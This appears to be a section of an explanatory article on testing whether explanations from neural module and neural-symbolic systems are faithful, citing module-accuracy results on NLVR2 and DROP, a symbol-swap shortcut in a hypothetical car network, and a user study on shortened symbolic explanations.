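The network's program finds the dogs, keeps the black ones and compares the two counts. These steps look like a complete explanation, but training usually rewards only the right final answer. In one example, the network correctly answered "false" although its find module had missed a dog. The module had merged finding dogs with selecting the black ones.

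To measure such errors, people marked the correct output of every module for 536 examples from NLVR2, a set of statements about pairs of photographs. The researchers also supplied the correct programs, so a wrong program couldn't cause the errors. They used F1 to score the image regions each module chose. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the software that proposed regions sometimes missed an object.

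| Version | Correct answers | Module score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without modules | 71.7% | None |
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by adding up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Restricted counting module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Restricted, and modules receive only their own words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Restricted, with extra supervision | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Restricted, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

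The version with the flexible counting module was the most accurate modular system but had by far the worst module score. The counting module received image features as well as the find module's output, so it could do some of the finding itself. In one case, the find module produced meaningless probabilities for most regions, yet the counting module correctly counted three objects. Adding up the probabilities instead prevents this, but then twenty regions at 5% each count as one object. The restricted module learns to ignore unlikely and overlapping regions without access to the image features.

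Giving modules only their own words prevents another shortcut. Language networks normally mix information between neighboring words, so in the phrase "red car", the features for "car" may also contain "red". The find module could then search for red cars, making the filter module redundant. For the extra supervision, the researchers first trained find and filter on simpler questions from another dataset, with labels for the correct regions. This improved the module score without reducing accuracy.

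The best version reached only about half the possible score. It did much better with common objects, averaging 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins. An average over all objects would therefore be a poor guide to whether a particular explanation is right.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested networks that answer questions about written passages, measuring each module's error on 215 labelled questions from a dataset called DROP. Supervising the modules that find numbers and dates reduced the overall error from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers. Modules without such labels also improved. In networks trained without example programs, removing a module that could answer directly from the text reduced the error from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

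Supervising the modules helped networks answer new kinds of questions on DROP, but not on the photographs. When networks trained on DROP questions about maximums and "greater than" were tested on minimums and "less than", supervision raised their score from 32.3 to 78.3. On the photographs, the network whose modules did their jobs worst tended to score best.

These experiments compare a module's output with human labels, so they mainly test what the output means. To test directly whether the output determined the answer, one could replace the find module's output with the correct regions and check whether the count changes accordingly.

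Later evidence supports the original finding, but it seems no one has independently replicated the study exactly. *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (2021), a follow-up that shares authors with the original study, again found modules that did the wrong job on DROP. For example, a module that should have found every field goal found only the longest. Training on pairs of questions that share a step, and requiring the same output for that step, reduced the module error from 46.3 to 13.0. The review *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021) describes a different module network whose intermediate outputs were mostly as intended, although one module had learned only to prepare the data for the next.

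### What the tests miss

A symbol can pass all the interventions and still have the wrong meaning. Suppose the car's network has swapped its symbols, a reasoning shortcut that leaves every action correct. When a pedestrian is ahead, it outputs 0.9 for red_light and 0.2 for pedestrian. Setting red_light to 0 lowers the probability of stopping from 0.92 to 0.20, and isolating red_light recovers 98% of the score, exactly as with a real red light.

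The swap test can detect this error if the engineer works out the rule's predictions from human labels of what each scene contains. The network's output then matches the rule's prediction in only 10 of the 16 swaps. If she uses the network's own scores instead, it matches in all 16. Even with human labels, a red_light symbol that also responds to red shop signs passes every test if none of the labelled images contains such a sign.

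A system can also follow its own rules faithfully and still be wrong about the world. Yu and Ha trained LiFTER to predict whether simulated casualties would survive, and used its traces to find treatments that changed its prediction from death to survival. They found such treatments for six casualties and tested them in Pulse, a separate simulator of human physiology. Five of the casualties survived, but the sixth died even though LiFTER had predicted that the treatment would work.

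### Testing whether people understand

Even a faithful explanation may contain too much detail for people to use. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested two ways to shorten explanations from a rule-based program. There was no neural network in the study. Removal leaves out conditions that make no difference among the cases under consideration, and clustering merges conditions that have the same effect. One of their examples is this rule:

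scent ← spiky ∧ (water ∨ mud) ∧ large_head

A flower has a scent if its leaves are spiky, it grows in water or mud, and its head is larger than its leaves. If every flower in the set has spiky leaves, removal drops that condition. Clustering replaces a specific habitat, such as "water", with "water or mud".

The study used flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each of the three, participants saw two explained examples and then classified six new ones without explanations. One group saw full explanations, and the others saw explanations with clustering, removal or both.

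| Explanation | More accurate than with full explanations? | Faster than with full explanations? |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Yes | No significant difference |
| Removal | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering improves understanding and removal reduces effort. The evidence for clustering is better. Removal alone didn't make people significantly faster, though that group had only 15 people. The case for removal rests on the group with both changes, which was also faster than the group with clustering alone. None of the changes significantly affected confidence. The overall effect on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049), and the reported group sizes add up to 97, not the stated 99.

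A shorter explanation can help people even if it omits part of the computation. The original program checks whether the leaves are spiky, even if they always are. Someone who learned only the shortened rule would be wrong about a flower with smooth leaves, a large head and a wet habitat, so the explanation should state which cases the simplification covers.

People can also understand a false explanation. Participants in a study could learn that the brake-light network "stops for red lights" and apply that rule correctly to new scenes. Their answers would show that they understood the rule, but someone would have to run the network to test whether it uses the rule.

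### How studies evaluate explanations

Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies and found that evaluation methods varied widely. This makes designs hard to compare, because one study may report a surrogate's fidelity and another how often the outputs obey a rule. Experiments with people were scarce, and only a minority of the studies explicitly linked their explanations to policies or risk controls. Explanation is not a main subject of most neural-symbolic research. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* cites a review of 167 publications from 2020 to 2024, of which only 28% dealt with explainability.

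Stan and colleagues recommend reporting faithfulness and compliance with the rules alongside accuracy, and testing explanations for high-stakes uses with users or auditors. They also want shared test tasks with a machine-readable knowledge base. A program could then work out what each intervention should do, as the rule specifies for the car, and compare hundreds of systems in the same way.

For systems already in use, they recommend recording the model's version, the rules active in each decision, and a hash of each input and output. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which an auditor can use to confirm that she has the original image. She can't recover the image from the hash, so she can repeat the decision with red_light set to 0 only if someone has also stored the image.
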